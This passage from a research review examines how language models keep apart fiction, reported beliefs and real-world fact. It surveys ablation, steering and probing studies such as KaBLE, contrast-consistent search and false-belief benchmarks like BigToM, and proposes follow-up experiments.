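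Removing the features had the largest effect. Llama had 1,211 of them, about 0.1% of the total. Without them, the model predicted story-like texts noticeably worse, while its predictions of other texts worsened less. The texts it wrote scored 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on each of the three scales, compared with about 0.1 points lower when the researchers removed the same number of random features. In one example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about a rider who hits a pothole. With only the character features removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience.

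Removing all the narrative features also made the models worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story, by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama compared with removing random features. The effects on truthfulness were inconsistent. Both models chose true answers over popular misconceptions 2 to 3 points more often, but Gemma became slightly worse at preferring replies faithful to a given source.

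Narrativity isn't the same as fictionality, though. An astronaut's memoir of the landing is a true story with high narrativity, while an encyclopedia article from an invented world is fictional but has low narrativity. The features therefore can't mark content as fictional by themselves. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the features help a model keep track of what is true in a story. One could test this by removing them while a model reads the hoax novel, then asking where the landing took place in the novel and in reality. If the features help the model distinguish the two, removing them should make it confuse the answers more than a general loss of comprehension would.

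In an earlier study based on behaviour alone, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) argued that an author needs a stable picture of the world before changing parts of it. They asked nine models about 885 statements in several wordings, such as "Is this true?" and "I believe the following statement is false. Do you think I am right?" Only GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller zephyr-7b-alpha gave fairly stable answers. Mistral-7B, for instance, denied that computer companies release faulty programs on purpose to sell upgrades. When the user said they disbelieved the same claim, the model agreed with them but then called this a common practice.

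Khatun and Brown also asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement is true. When the statement was that unicorns exist, every story began in a world without unicorns, and then someone went into the jungle and found one. None of the stories was set in a world where unicorns are ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown see this as a sign that the models have no picture of the world that they can alter.

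In these stories, the model may instead start from the remembered fact and let the premise override it only halfway through. A doubter who finds a unicorn is also a conventional plot that satisfies the request. Stability under rewording measures how firm a model's default beliefs are, not how well it follows a fictional world, and a model with firm beliefs could still lose track of what is true in a novel. The models also date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

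### Text and memory compared with fiction and fact

The knob controls whether a model answers from the text or from memory, which is different from choosing between fiction and fact. The two would be hard to tell apart in Minder and colleagues' data, because the text is always false and the memory almost always right. Neeman and colleagues mention a case where the text is right and the memory is outdated, because the model learned who the president was before an election and the text is a recent article.

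| What the model has read | Question | Text's answer | Remembered answer | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hoax novel | Where did the landing take place? | a film set | the Moon | the Moon |
| A newspaper from after the election | Who is president? | the new president | the old president | the new president |
| Nothing | Who carried the One Ring? | none | Frodo | nothing for it to be true of |

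Turning the knob to memory corrects the answer about the landing but makes the answer about the president wrong. A model that treated text as fiction and memory as fact would reject the news. Memory also can't be equated with fact, because it contains the plots of famous novels as well as history, as the question about the One Ring shows. The knob therefore selects whether the model answers from the text or from memory, without determining whether that source is fictional.

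In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for questions with a contradictory passage from the average for the same questions alone. Moving activations along the resulting direction made four models rely more on memory, and moving them the other way made them rely more on the passage. The shift toward memory raised the share of remembered answers on one dataset from 33% to 81% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 47% to 55% in Qwen3-8B. Some intermediate settings produced answers that mixed the two sources or hesitated between them.

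Pushing the models towards the text also helped them use retrieved documents, recall earlier conversations and follow written rules. This fits a general preference for information in the prompt better than a signal that marks the prompt as fiction, because a model should normally take retrieved documents and rules at face value.

To find a signal for fiction, an experiment would have to hold the source of the answer constant. Suppose that a novel and a newspaper contain the same sentence about a new president. After the novel, the model is asked who is president in the novel, and after the newspaper, who is president in reality. Both answers come from the text, so a knob for the source should have the same setting in both cases, while a signal for fiction should differ. The cup sentence raises the same problem for the knob, because the text contains both the color Anna believes the cup to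 be, blue, and its real color, red. Choosing between them takes a selector that separates belief from reality.

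## Reported content: "believes", "knows" and "says"

In the cup sentence, Anna only believes that the cup is blue, so a reader doesn't conclude that it is. The reader could conclude this if the verb were "knows". Nobody can know something false, so "Anna knows that *p*" implies that the claim *p* is true. Linguists call verbs like this factive. "Believes", "thinks" and "says" are non-factive, so *p* may be true or false when it follows them.

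The implication usually remains when the sentence is negated. "Anna doesn't know that the cup is blue" still suggests that the cup is blue, whereas "Anna doesn't believe that the cup is blue" leaves the colour open. But readers don't have to accept *p* just because the verb is factive, since people often say "I know" about things that are false. A reader who can see that the cup is red should still believe it is red and reject the claim that Anna knows it is blue.

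A clause after one of these verbs is about the smallest frame a text can have. A researcher can change the frame by changing one word, from "knows" to "believes", whereas using a novel or a long conversation as the frame also changes the text's topic, style and length. The frame ends with the clause, so only a few words later the model has to answer a question about the cup's real colour without relying on Anna's belief that it is blue.

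Computer scientists have built the same distinction into languages for writing access rules. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes one, DKAL, in which a party that hears a claim learns only that the speaker made it, and needs a further rule before it can treat the claim as known. The paper contrasts this with a software agent that chooses between packages. The agent read in one package's description that a rival package was frozen, and took this as fact. Telling the model who was speaking didn't solve the problem.

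### "I believe" and "James believes"

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested language models on belief, knowledge and fact with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" X is true in 500 of the questions and false in the other 500, but the right answer is always yes. A companion task keeps the statement but asks whether X is true. Other tasks attribute the belief to a third person or use "know".

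The scores from 2024 describe models that have long been replaced. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models treated the word "know" as a sign that a claim was true. This inference is reasonable unless the speaker is mistaken. English speakers also use the word loosely, as when someone whose team won says "I just knew we would lose".

According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the journal version came out in 2025 and covers 13,000 questions and 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The table combines figures from the publisher's press release (Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025) and a news digest (Briefly's *LLMs struggle to distinguish between facts and beliefs*).

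| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true facts | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on false facts | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe" when the belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| The same drop for a third person's belief | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models could therefore report other people's false beliefs almost as well as their true ones. They had trouble with the user's own false beliefs, and better factual knowledge had hardly helped. This error is the opposite of the one in the hoax novel. The model lets its own assessment of the facts override what the user said they believed, rather than taking the reported claim as fact.

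The difference may arise because assistants learn to correct their users. A user who says "I believe that X" is often inviting the assistant to check X, while "James believes that X" is usually just information about James. "Do I believe that X?" is also an odd question right after the user has said so, and a model might reasonably interpret it as meaning something else.

### Checking the claim instead of the belief

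Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They gave the first-person task to ten more recent open models, using "believe" and 18 expressions in its place. With "believe", the models were right on average 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 93% of false beliefs, but a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model acknowledged only 33%, compared with 94% of true ones.

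The gap between accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did better when the claim was false. Stated confidence of up to 80% made little difference, at least in the five largest models. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, those models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

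Some of the answers counted as errors with "remember" may be correct. "Remember that" is normally factive, as in the example "Jo remembered that Bo left" from *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018). If Bo never left, Jo can't remember that he did, so a model that answers "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" is arguably right when X is false. But this can't be the main cause of the gap, because "am certain" isn't factive and shows nearly the same gap.

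The models' written reasoning shows more directly what goes wrong. In about 43% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the model mainly reasoned about whether the claim was true. On false claims, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models that their job wasn't fact-checking, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts first lowered it to 37.2%. The models can evidently recover what the user believes, but by default they often judge whether the claim is true instead.

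Nguyen and Salim also found that when the claim was false, the last token of the prompt attended more to the claim before wrong answers than before right ones. The difference was significant in nine of the ten models. They then reduced attention from the answer's tokens to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of false beliefs that the model acknowledged from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy on whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention changed little in most of the other models. The other tokens of the prompt still contained information about the claim, so the intervention affected only one of the ways that information could reach the answer. The experiment can't show whether the model stored one verdict on the claim or two.

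### When a report sways the answer about the world

The opposite error, in which someone's belief changes the model's answers about the world, needs a different test. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) put a false claim before a question in 19 kinds of wording. "The capital of France is London" might appear as a plain statement, a supposition, a rumour, or a belief held by the user's brother. They asked whether London is the capital and, separately, whether Paris is. They counted a model as following the text only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. For each model, they kept only facts it got right without the false claim.

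The measure was the number of answers that followed the text, divided by the number that followed either the text or the model's memory. For belief reports, this comes close to measuring leakage, because the models had answered correctly without the report.

Across 16 models, belief reports, counterfactuals, rhetorical questions and claims with "might" ranked significantly lower on this measure than they would in a random ordering. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked significantly higher. These are only rankings, so belief reports may still have had an effect despite ranking low.

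Neither "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" nor the brother's belief implies that London is the capital. Models may therefore be responding to the source's credibility, which is sensible if they treat the claim as evidence. But the two wordings differ in both source and verb, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The test also has no version in which the brother "knows" that London is the capital. The closest cases are sentences that take the claim for granted, such as "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?", and these ranked neither significantly high nor low.

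Suppositions also ranked high, but this is weaker evidence of a mistake. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a question about France's capital is most naturally read as being about the supposed situation. The appropriate answer is then "London", which Du and colleagues would count as following the false claim.

### "Thinks" as a hint that the belief is false

A speaker who says "John thinks" instead of "John knows" may be hinting that John is wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. It is much weaker than an implication, since people also say "thinks" when they aren't sure.

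In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models pick up this hint. They used 192 short passages, all variations on a story in which John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. Half the passages end with words like "John thinks the book is in the" and half with words like "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that 41 open models gave to the object's old and new places, and used answers from 613 people who had completed the same passages.

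Both the models and the people favoured the old place more after "thinks" than after "looks for", even after controlling for whether John had seen the move. For people, the estimated effect was 1.02 in log odds, which makes the odds of naming the old place nearly three times as high. The median model's effect was 1.08, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Larger models tended to show stronger effects.

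Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for the effect of "thinks" on people. If writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false, a system that learns to predict text can learn the association. The same statistics didn't account for how people infer a belief from what a character saw. People responded more strongly than any model to whether John had seen the move, and they gave the expected answer 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average one. The model whose probabilities best matched people's answers explained only 26% of the variation between passages.

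A similar effect in models and people doesn't show that the cause is the same in both. Models are trained on far more text than anyone reads, and the study didn't include the strongest proprietary models. The passages also compare "thinks" with an action, "looks for", and contain no factive verb such as "knows". "Looks for" may prompt people to give the book's real location for reasons unrelated to anti-presupposition. An ending such as "John knows the book is in the" would test the explanation more directly.

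### Why consistency can't tell Alice's opinion from the truth

A reported opinion can also mislead a probe, as Alice's did in the film review experiment of Farquhar and colleagues in 2023. The formula that contrast-consistent search tries to minimise shows why. For each review, the probe gives a probability *p*⁺ to "it is positive" and *p*⁻ to "it is negative", and the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{reviews}} \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2$$

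The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because a probe could otherwise score perfectly by answering 0.5 every time.

In this example, Alice thinks reviews A and B are both negative. She is wrong about A, which is positive, and right about B. Each cell in the table gives *p*⁺ followed by *p*⁻.

| Probe | Review A | Review B | Loss |
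|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the review | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Tracks Alice's opinion | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Always undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agrees with everything | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |

The loss rules out the last two probes but not the second. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for any review leaves both terms unchanged, so swapping them review by review can turn a probe for the review into a probe for anything else without changing the loss.

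The probe that training finds then depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by ending each prompt at random with "Banana" or "Shed". The unsupervised probes dropped to chance on the reviews, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts by their final word. Logistic regression trained on labels for the right answer worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the information, but training for consistency alone wasn't enough to find it.

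The probes in the review experiment may not have represented Alice's opinion as an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" both in her opinion and in the answer to be scored. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes scored the possible answers for a new text before Alice had answered. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answer for companies, though the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. Since Alice gives the wrong answer on purpose, the probes that predicted it are better described as predicting what she would say than what she believes.

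Adding more consistency rules probably wouldn't help, because a character's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. Collin Burns, who introduced the method with colleagues, had suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. The models in these experiments are now old, but the argument about the loss applies to any model.

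### The same clause under different verbs

Nobody seems to have published a study that probes a model's activations on the same clause after different verbs or from different speakers. Tran cites a related result in which two language models held a dialogue, and one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. Steele and colleagues study a subspace for asserted beliefs in their cup sentences. Neither result shows whether "knows" and "believes" affect the activations for the clause differently.

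Such a study could start from four sentences about a cup whose colour the text mentions nowhere else:

| Sentence | Anna accepts that the cup is blue | The text implies that the cup is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Anna knows that the cup is blue | yes | yes |
| Anna doesn't know that the cup is blue | no | yes |
| Anna believes that the cup is blue | yes | no |
| Anna doesn't believe that the cup is blue | no | no |

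A researcher would apply a truth probe at the word "blue". If the scores follow the middle column, the probe tracks Anna's view, and if they follow the last column, it tracks what the text implies about the cup. Four equally high scores would suggest that the model represents the clause as true regardless of the verb. Four scores near zero would fit a model that stores the colour and evaluates whether the clause is true only when asked a question. Repeating the test with claims such as "the landing took place on a film set" would show how much default belief contributes to the scores.

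The probe might learn only that certain verbs tend to go with true clauses. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* provides a control for this by including verbs that support different inferences depending on the sentence structure. "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" implies that Bo left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that he didn't. A probe that had only learned to associate "remember" with truth would get the second sentence wrong.

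Another check is to put the attribution last, as in "The cup is blue, Anna believes". The words "Anna believes" come too late to affect the activations at "blue", so the score there should be the same as for a plain assertion. Any adjustment for "believes" would have to appear at the end of the sentence.

Varying the speaker would help explain the difference between "I believe" and "James believes". If the activations at the end of the clause represent the same truth value in both cases, the model probably goes wrong later, when it interprets the question. If the truth values already differ there, the model treats the user's claim differently from James's before it processes the question.

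To test whether a model uses the difference between "knows" and "believes", a researcher could replace its activations at "believes" in "Anna believes that the cup is blue" with those from "knows", then ask what colour the cup is. The text gives only Anna's belief about the colour, so the model should normally not give a definite answer. If the activations from "knows" make it answer "blue" without hedging, while those from another non-factive verb such as "thinks" don't, then the model uses factivity to decide whether reported content counts as fact.

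## What a character believes: probes on false-belief stories

A text can show what someone believes without using a verb such as "believes". If Anna leaves the room before Ben paints the blue cup red, a reader can work out that she still thinks it is blue. Psychologists have used stories like this since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, then sees it moved elsewhere. The child passes by saying that the person will look where they left it.

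Many studies of language models use BigToM, a set of short stories built on the same plan. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A researcher can follow either version with the statement that the pitcher holds oat milk or the statement that it holds almond milk. Each statement can be labeled true or false by what Noor believes and, separately, by what a reader of the whole story knows.

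| Version | "The milk pitcher contains…" | True according to Noor | True according to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

All four combinations of the labels occur, so the dataset is crossed. But its two frames are Noor's beliefs and the story, so no label records what is true in the actual world.

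### Two labels in the attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes for both labels on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They gave the model a story and a statement, without a question, and recorded activations at the last token. They probed each attention head separately. A layer's attention heads work in parallel, and each moves its own selection of information between tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each label, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

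| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's label | 97.8% | 50% |
| The protagonist's label | 78.3% | 50% |
| Which of the four combinations applies | 79.0% | 25% |

Many heads predicted the reader's label well, but most predicted the protagonist's no better than chance. The exceptions were in the middle layers. The results for DeepSeek-7B-Chat showed the same bias towards the reader.

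A head could do fairly well on the protagonist's label without representing anyone's belief. Suppose it contains only two pieces of information, whether the statement is true in the story (*t*) and whether the protagonist saw the change (*s*), each +1 for yes and −1 for no. A linear probe then computes

$$\text{score} = at + cs + b$$

The protagonist accepts the statement when *t* and *s* are equal. The scores for those two cases are *a* + *c* + *b* and −*a* − *c* + *b*, which add up to 2*b*. The scores for the two cases where the protagonist rejects it also add up to 2*b*. To get all four cases right, the probe would need positive scores for the first pair and negative scores for the second, but then the two sums couldn't be equal. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

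The best head's 78.3% is only slightly above this limit. However, a probe that got exactly three cases right would score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% when the protagonist saw the change and 76.2% when they missed it, with little variation between splits. So the head probably contains a noisy signal for the protagonist's view.

The probe for all four combinations is weaker evidence, because a linear classifier with four outputs can identify the combination perfectly from *t* and *s* alone. The head would have to encode that Noor missed the swap, but not what she believes as a result.

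### Changing the answers

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what the models say. They steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions such as whether Ravi believes a branch has ripe mangoes, after a monkey has eaten them. The last row of the table uses the four-way probe's direction for statements that the protagonist accepts and the reader rejects.

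| Direction | Mistral, change seen | Mistral, change missed | Mistral, both right | DeepSeek, change seen | DeepSeek, change missed | DeepSeek, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
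| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

In Mistral, the last direction nearly doubled the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in both versions. In DeepSeek, it improved answers about changes the protagonist missed but worsened answers about changes the protagonist saw, so the share of stories with both answers correct hardly changed. The direction seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that the protagonist is mistaken, without making it better at identifying when that is true.

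It is also unclear whether the direction represents the protagonist's belief or the facts from which a reader would infer it. Pushing a model towards "the protagonist didn't see it" would also help on stories where the protagonist missed the change and hurt on those where the protagonist saw it. Zhu and colleagues found that the directions were most sensitive to the words describing the protagonist's desire and first action, the change, and whether the protagonist noticed it, a pattern that fits both interpretations.

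Some of Mistral's original errors were also only errors of format. In one story, a cat crushes some tomatoes unnoticed. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect, and this was graded as wrong. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model choosing the letter that matches an answer it already had.

The direction also helped on ToMi, a benchmark whose stories are very different from BigToM's. It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction gave 63.3%. Accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed at about 57.5%.

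### Larger models and reworded prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on twelve models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads. Accuracy on the protagonist's label rose with model size, reaching about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which was trained on far less text. Fine-tuning the models as assistants raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models but made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

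Probes for the reader's label reached almost 100% in the early layers of most models, and even the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. It seems unlikely that such a small model follows these plots so well. In both versions of Noor's story, "almond milk" is true and "oat milk" is false, so the reader's label depends only on the statement, and there may be an easier way to get it right. A probe can't memorise "almond milk" for use on new stories, but in many BigToM stories the change is a mishap, such as flowers wilting or a projector losing power. The probe could learn that statements describing mishaps are usually true. Testing it on the statements without their stories would show how much this matters.

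Bortoletto and colleagues ran two control tests. Probes trained on randomly shuffled versions of the protagonist's labels performed at chance, so the original probes didn't succeed merely because they had thousands of adjustable weights. Probes restricted to the few dimensions along which the activations varied most also kept most of their accuracy. These controls show that the activations contain a regular pattern related to the labels. They can't rule out that the probes rely on a shortcut in the stories, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels.

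The researchers also changed the prompts by adding ten random tokens to the statement, putting an unrelated statement next to it, specifying that it referred to the end of the story, or stating the protagonist's initial belief. They expected the first two changes to lower accuracy and the last two to raise it. Even changes that did not alter the meaning could make the protagonist's belief harder to decode. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reader's view was much more stable. That stability is less impressive if the reader's label depends partly on the statement's wording.

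Bortoletto and colleagues also significantly improved performance on several BigToM tasks with a simpler form of steering. They averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong completions, then added that average while the models processed their answers. The improvement suggests that the models could often give better answers than they did without steering. It is weaker evidence about how a model arrives at its answer when nobody intervenes.

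### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers wrote stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They told the model that a character has beliefs only about actions the character performs or observes, and told it to answer "unknown" otherwise. The model answered about 95% of questions about these beliefs correctly.

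Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels things by their order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottles, cups and drinks have similar labels. When someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model proceeds as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters' and objects' names hold their order labels.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, alongside a label that marks coffee as the second drink. This binds the character, object and drink together.
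3. The question also mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their labels reach the last token by layer 34. Attention matches these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. The last token holds this label in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

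The evidence comes from interchange interventions. In one of them, the first drink in the original story is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed it to "beer", which is not the correct answer for either story. This is what one would expect if the activations at those layers represent "first drink" rather than a particular drink.

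To test the binding step, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences and exchanged the activations at the drink names. This changed the answer to the other drink most reliably when they made the exchange between layers 33 and 38. Exchanging the labels at the character and object names in layers 20 to 34 also changed the answer, but only when they kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of each label changed together and still matched, so the model found the original drink.

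Another lookback handles what one character sees of another's actions. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", Bob should know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other's actions into a story in which he couldn't, then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

| Where they copied the activations | Layers where the answer changed |
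|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

In layers 24 to 31, neither change was enough by itself, again because the model compares two copies of a label, one at the sentence about visibility and one at the question. Changing only one copy prevents a match. When the copies do match, the model seems to retrieve the order label of the observed character, which it can use to find what that character did. This is less certain, and the evidence comes from blocking attention to earlier sentences.

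This mechanism resembles the fourth encoding, in which a model stores values and retrieves one when a question needs it. It doesn't require the model to store whether each character believes "the cup contains coffee". Choosing between a character's belief and reality may need an additional mechanism. Steele and colleagues attribute this choice to separate routers at the question's position.

The main stories of Prakash and colleagues contain no false beliefs, because nobody replaces the beer or the coffee. A character who hasn't seen the cup being filled doesn't know what is in it. The researchers therefore repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, which contains false beliefs. Interventions on the answer lookback worked in similar layers, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't make all the same changes to BigToM's stories.

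### When the ability appears in training

If models track beliefs with several steps of this kind, smaller or less trained ones may manage only some of them. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different stages of training. It reused Trott and colleagues' 192 passages about a character who may not know that someone has moved an object, and again compared the probabilities the models gave to the old and new places. This measures the models' behaviour, not their internal representations.

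The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo model did not improve either, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in the first stage of training. A model therefore seems to need both enough parameters and enough training data.

At the end of that stage, these two models did better than chance on false beliefs only if the last sentence said what the character "thinks", and worse than chance if it said where the character "looks". Around the time the 13-billion-parameter model became sensitive to "thinks", its accuracy suddenly fell on passages where the character had seen the move and the right answer was the new place. The bias caused by "thinks" therefore accounts for some of its apparent success. Later training as an assistant did help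 with false beliefs when "thinks" was absent.

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the plot, for instance by having them complete "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". This ability generally came earlier and reached a higher level than the ability to attribute beliefs. That order makes sense, because a reader has to know where the shovel went to understand what a character missed.

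But even the best model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo, handled the stories inconsistently. When the researchers asked about the character who had moved the object, and who must therefore know where it is, the model's answer still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. If the other character had not seen it, the model favoured the old place, even though the first character had just taken the object from there. One character's ignorance can evidently affect the belief a model attributes to another. A probe trained on stories with only one relevant believer would not reveal this.

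Steele and colleagues found a size threshold with a different test, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to track Carol's view reliably, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. Only Qwen2.5 appears at both sizes, so differences between model families could account for part of the gap. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 succeeded here but did poorly on some of Rivière and colleagues' longer passages, so the size threshold depends on how hard the story is.

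### Word order and other shortcuts

Critics usually object that a system can pass false-belief tests without considering anyone's beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts two well-known studies. In 2024, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, so she is mistaken about the contents. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still said she expected chocolate.

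Probes can use shortcuts too, and each study controls for only some of them. In Noor's story, almond milk is mentioned after oat milk. A probe that detects whether the statement names the last-mentioned milk gets the reader's label right every time and Noor's label right half the time. So recency could explain the very high accuracy for the reader's view but not the 78.3% for the protagonist's.

| Study | Control | What remains open |
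|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | a seen and a missed version of each story; separate stories for steering tests | the changed state usually comes last |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | shuffled labels; probes with fewer dimensions | the stories have the same order |
| Prakash and colleagues | reversed sentences and new drinks | few templates, mostly about ignorance |
| Rivière and colleagues | two mentions of each place, with the order varied | no internal evidence |
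| Steele and colleagues | random order of events; two colours in the text | few templates |

As a control, Steele and colleagues varied whether the painter Carol saw acted first or last. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 87% of the questions about Carol correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter model on what one character thinks another believes. It got 94% right when the text mentioned only one colour but 28% when it mentioned two, because it could no longer find the answer by copying the only colour mentioned.

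Prakash and colleagues' results complicate the objection, because relying on order of appearance is a fault only when order alone determines the answer. Their model uses order to find the right drink. When Carla and her cup move to the front of the story, their labels and the drink's label change together, so the model still finds what she poured.

Images can make word order less useful to a probe. *CARD* (2026) trains probes for belief on the attention heads of vision-language models. Its scenarios show characters on a grid who can see only five cells in any direction, so a character's belief is true or false depending on whether an event happens within that distance. The paper uses 222 scenarios to train the probes and a separate 222 for evaluation.

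Even without any such shortcut, a signal for outdated information may not be specific to minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes stories about outdated records as a control. In one, a transit agency delays a bus after printing its schedule, and the question is when the bus departs according to the printed schedule. This question has the same structure as asking where Tom will look for his keys after Mia has moved them. If a probe for Tom's belief also works on the schedule question, it probably tracks what holds in some frame other than the story's present, whether that frame is a document or a mind.

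### The reader's view is still inside the story

A probe for the reader's label detects what is true within the story. For example, "the pitcher contains almond milk" is true only in Noor's story. Noor is fictional, and the model learned nothing about her pitcher in training that the story could contradict. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the reader's label as the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise treats the contrast between protagonist and reader as one between self and other.

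As with the statements about Peter Pan, a probe could predict the reader's label perfectly and still follow either the story or default belief when the two conflict. At best, the two labels can show that a model separates a character's view from the facts of a story. This is relevant to whether models have separate verdicts, since a model with only one readout couldn't provide both. It doesn't establish that the model has a third verdict for the actual world.

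A story about a real fact could test all three. Suppose a novel is set in an Australia that moved its capital from Canberra to Perth years ago. Ida, who knows this, spends the winter at an Antarctic station without a radio. While she is away, the government moves the capital again, to Adelaide.

| Statement | Ida believes it | True in the novel | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth is the capital of Australia | yes | no | no |
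| Adelaide is the capital of Australia | no | yes | no |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | no | no | yes |

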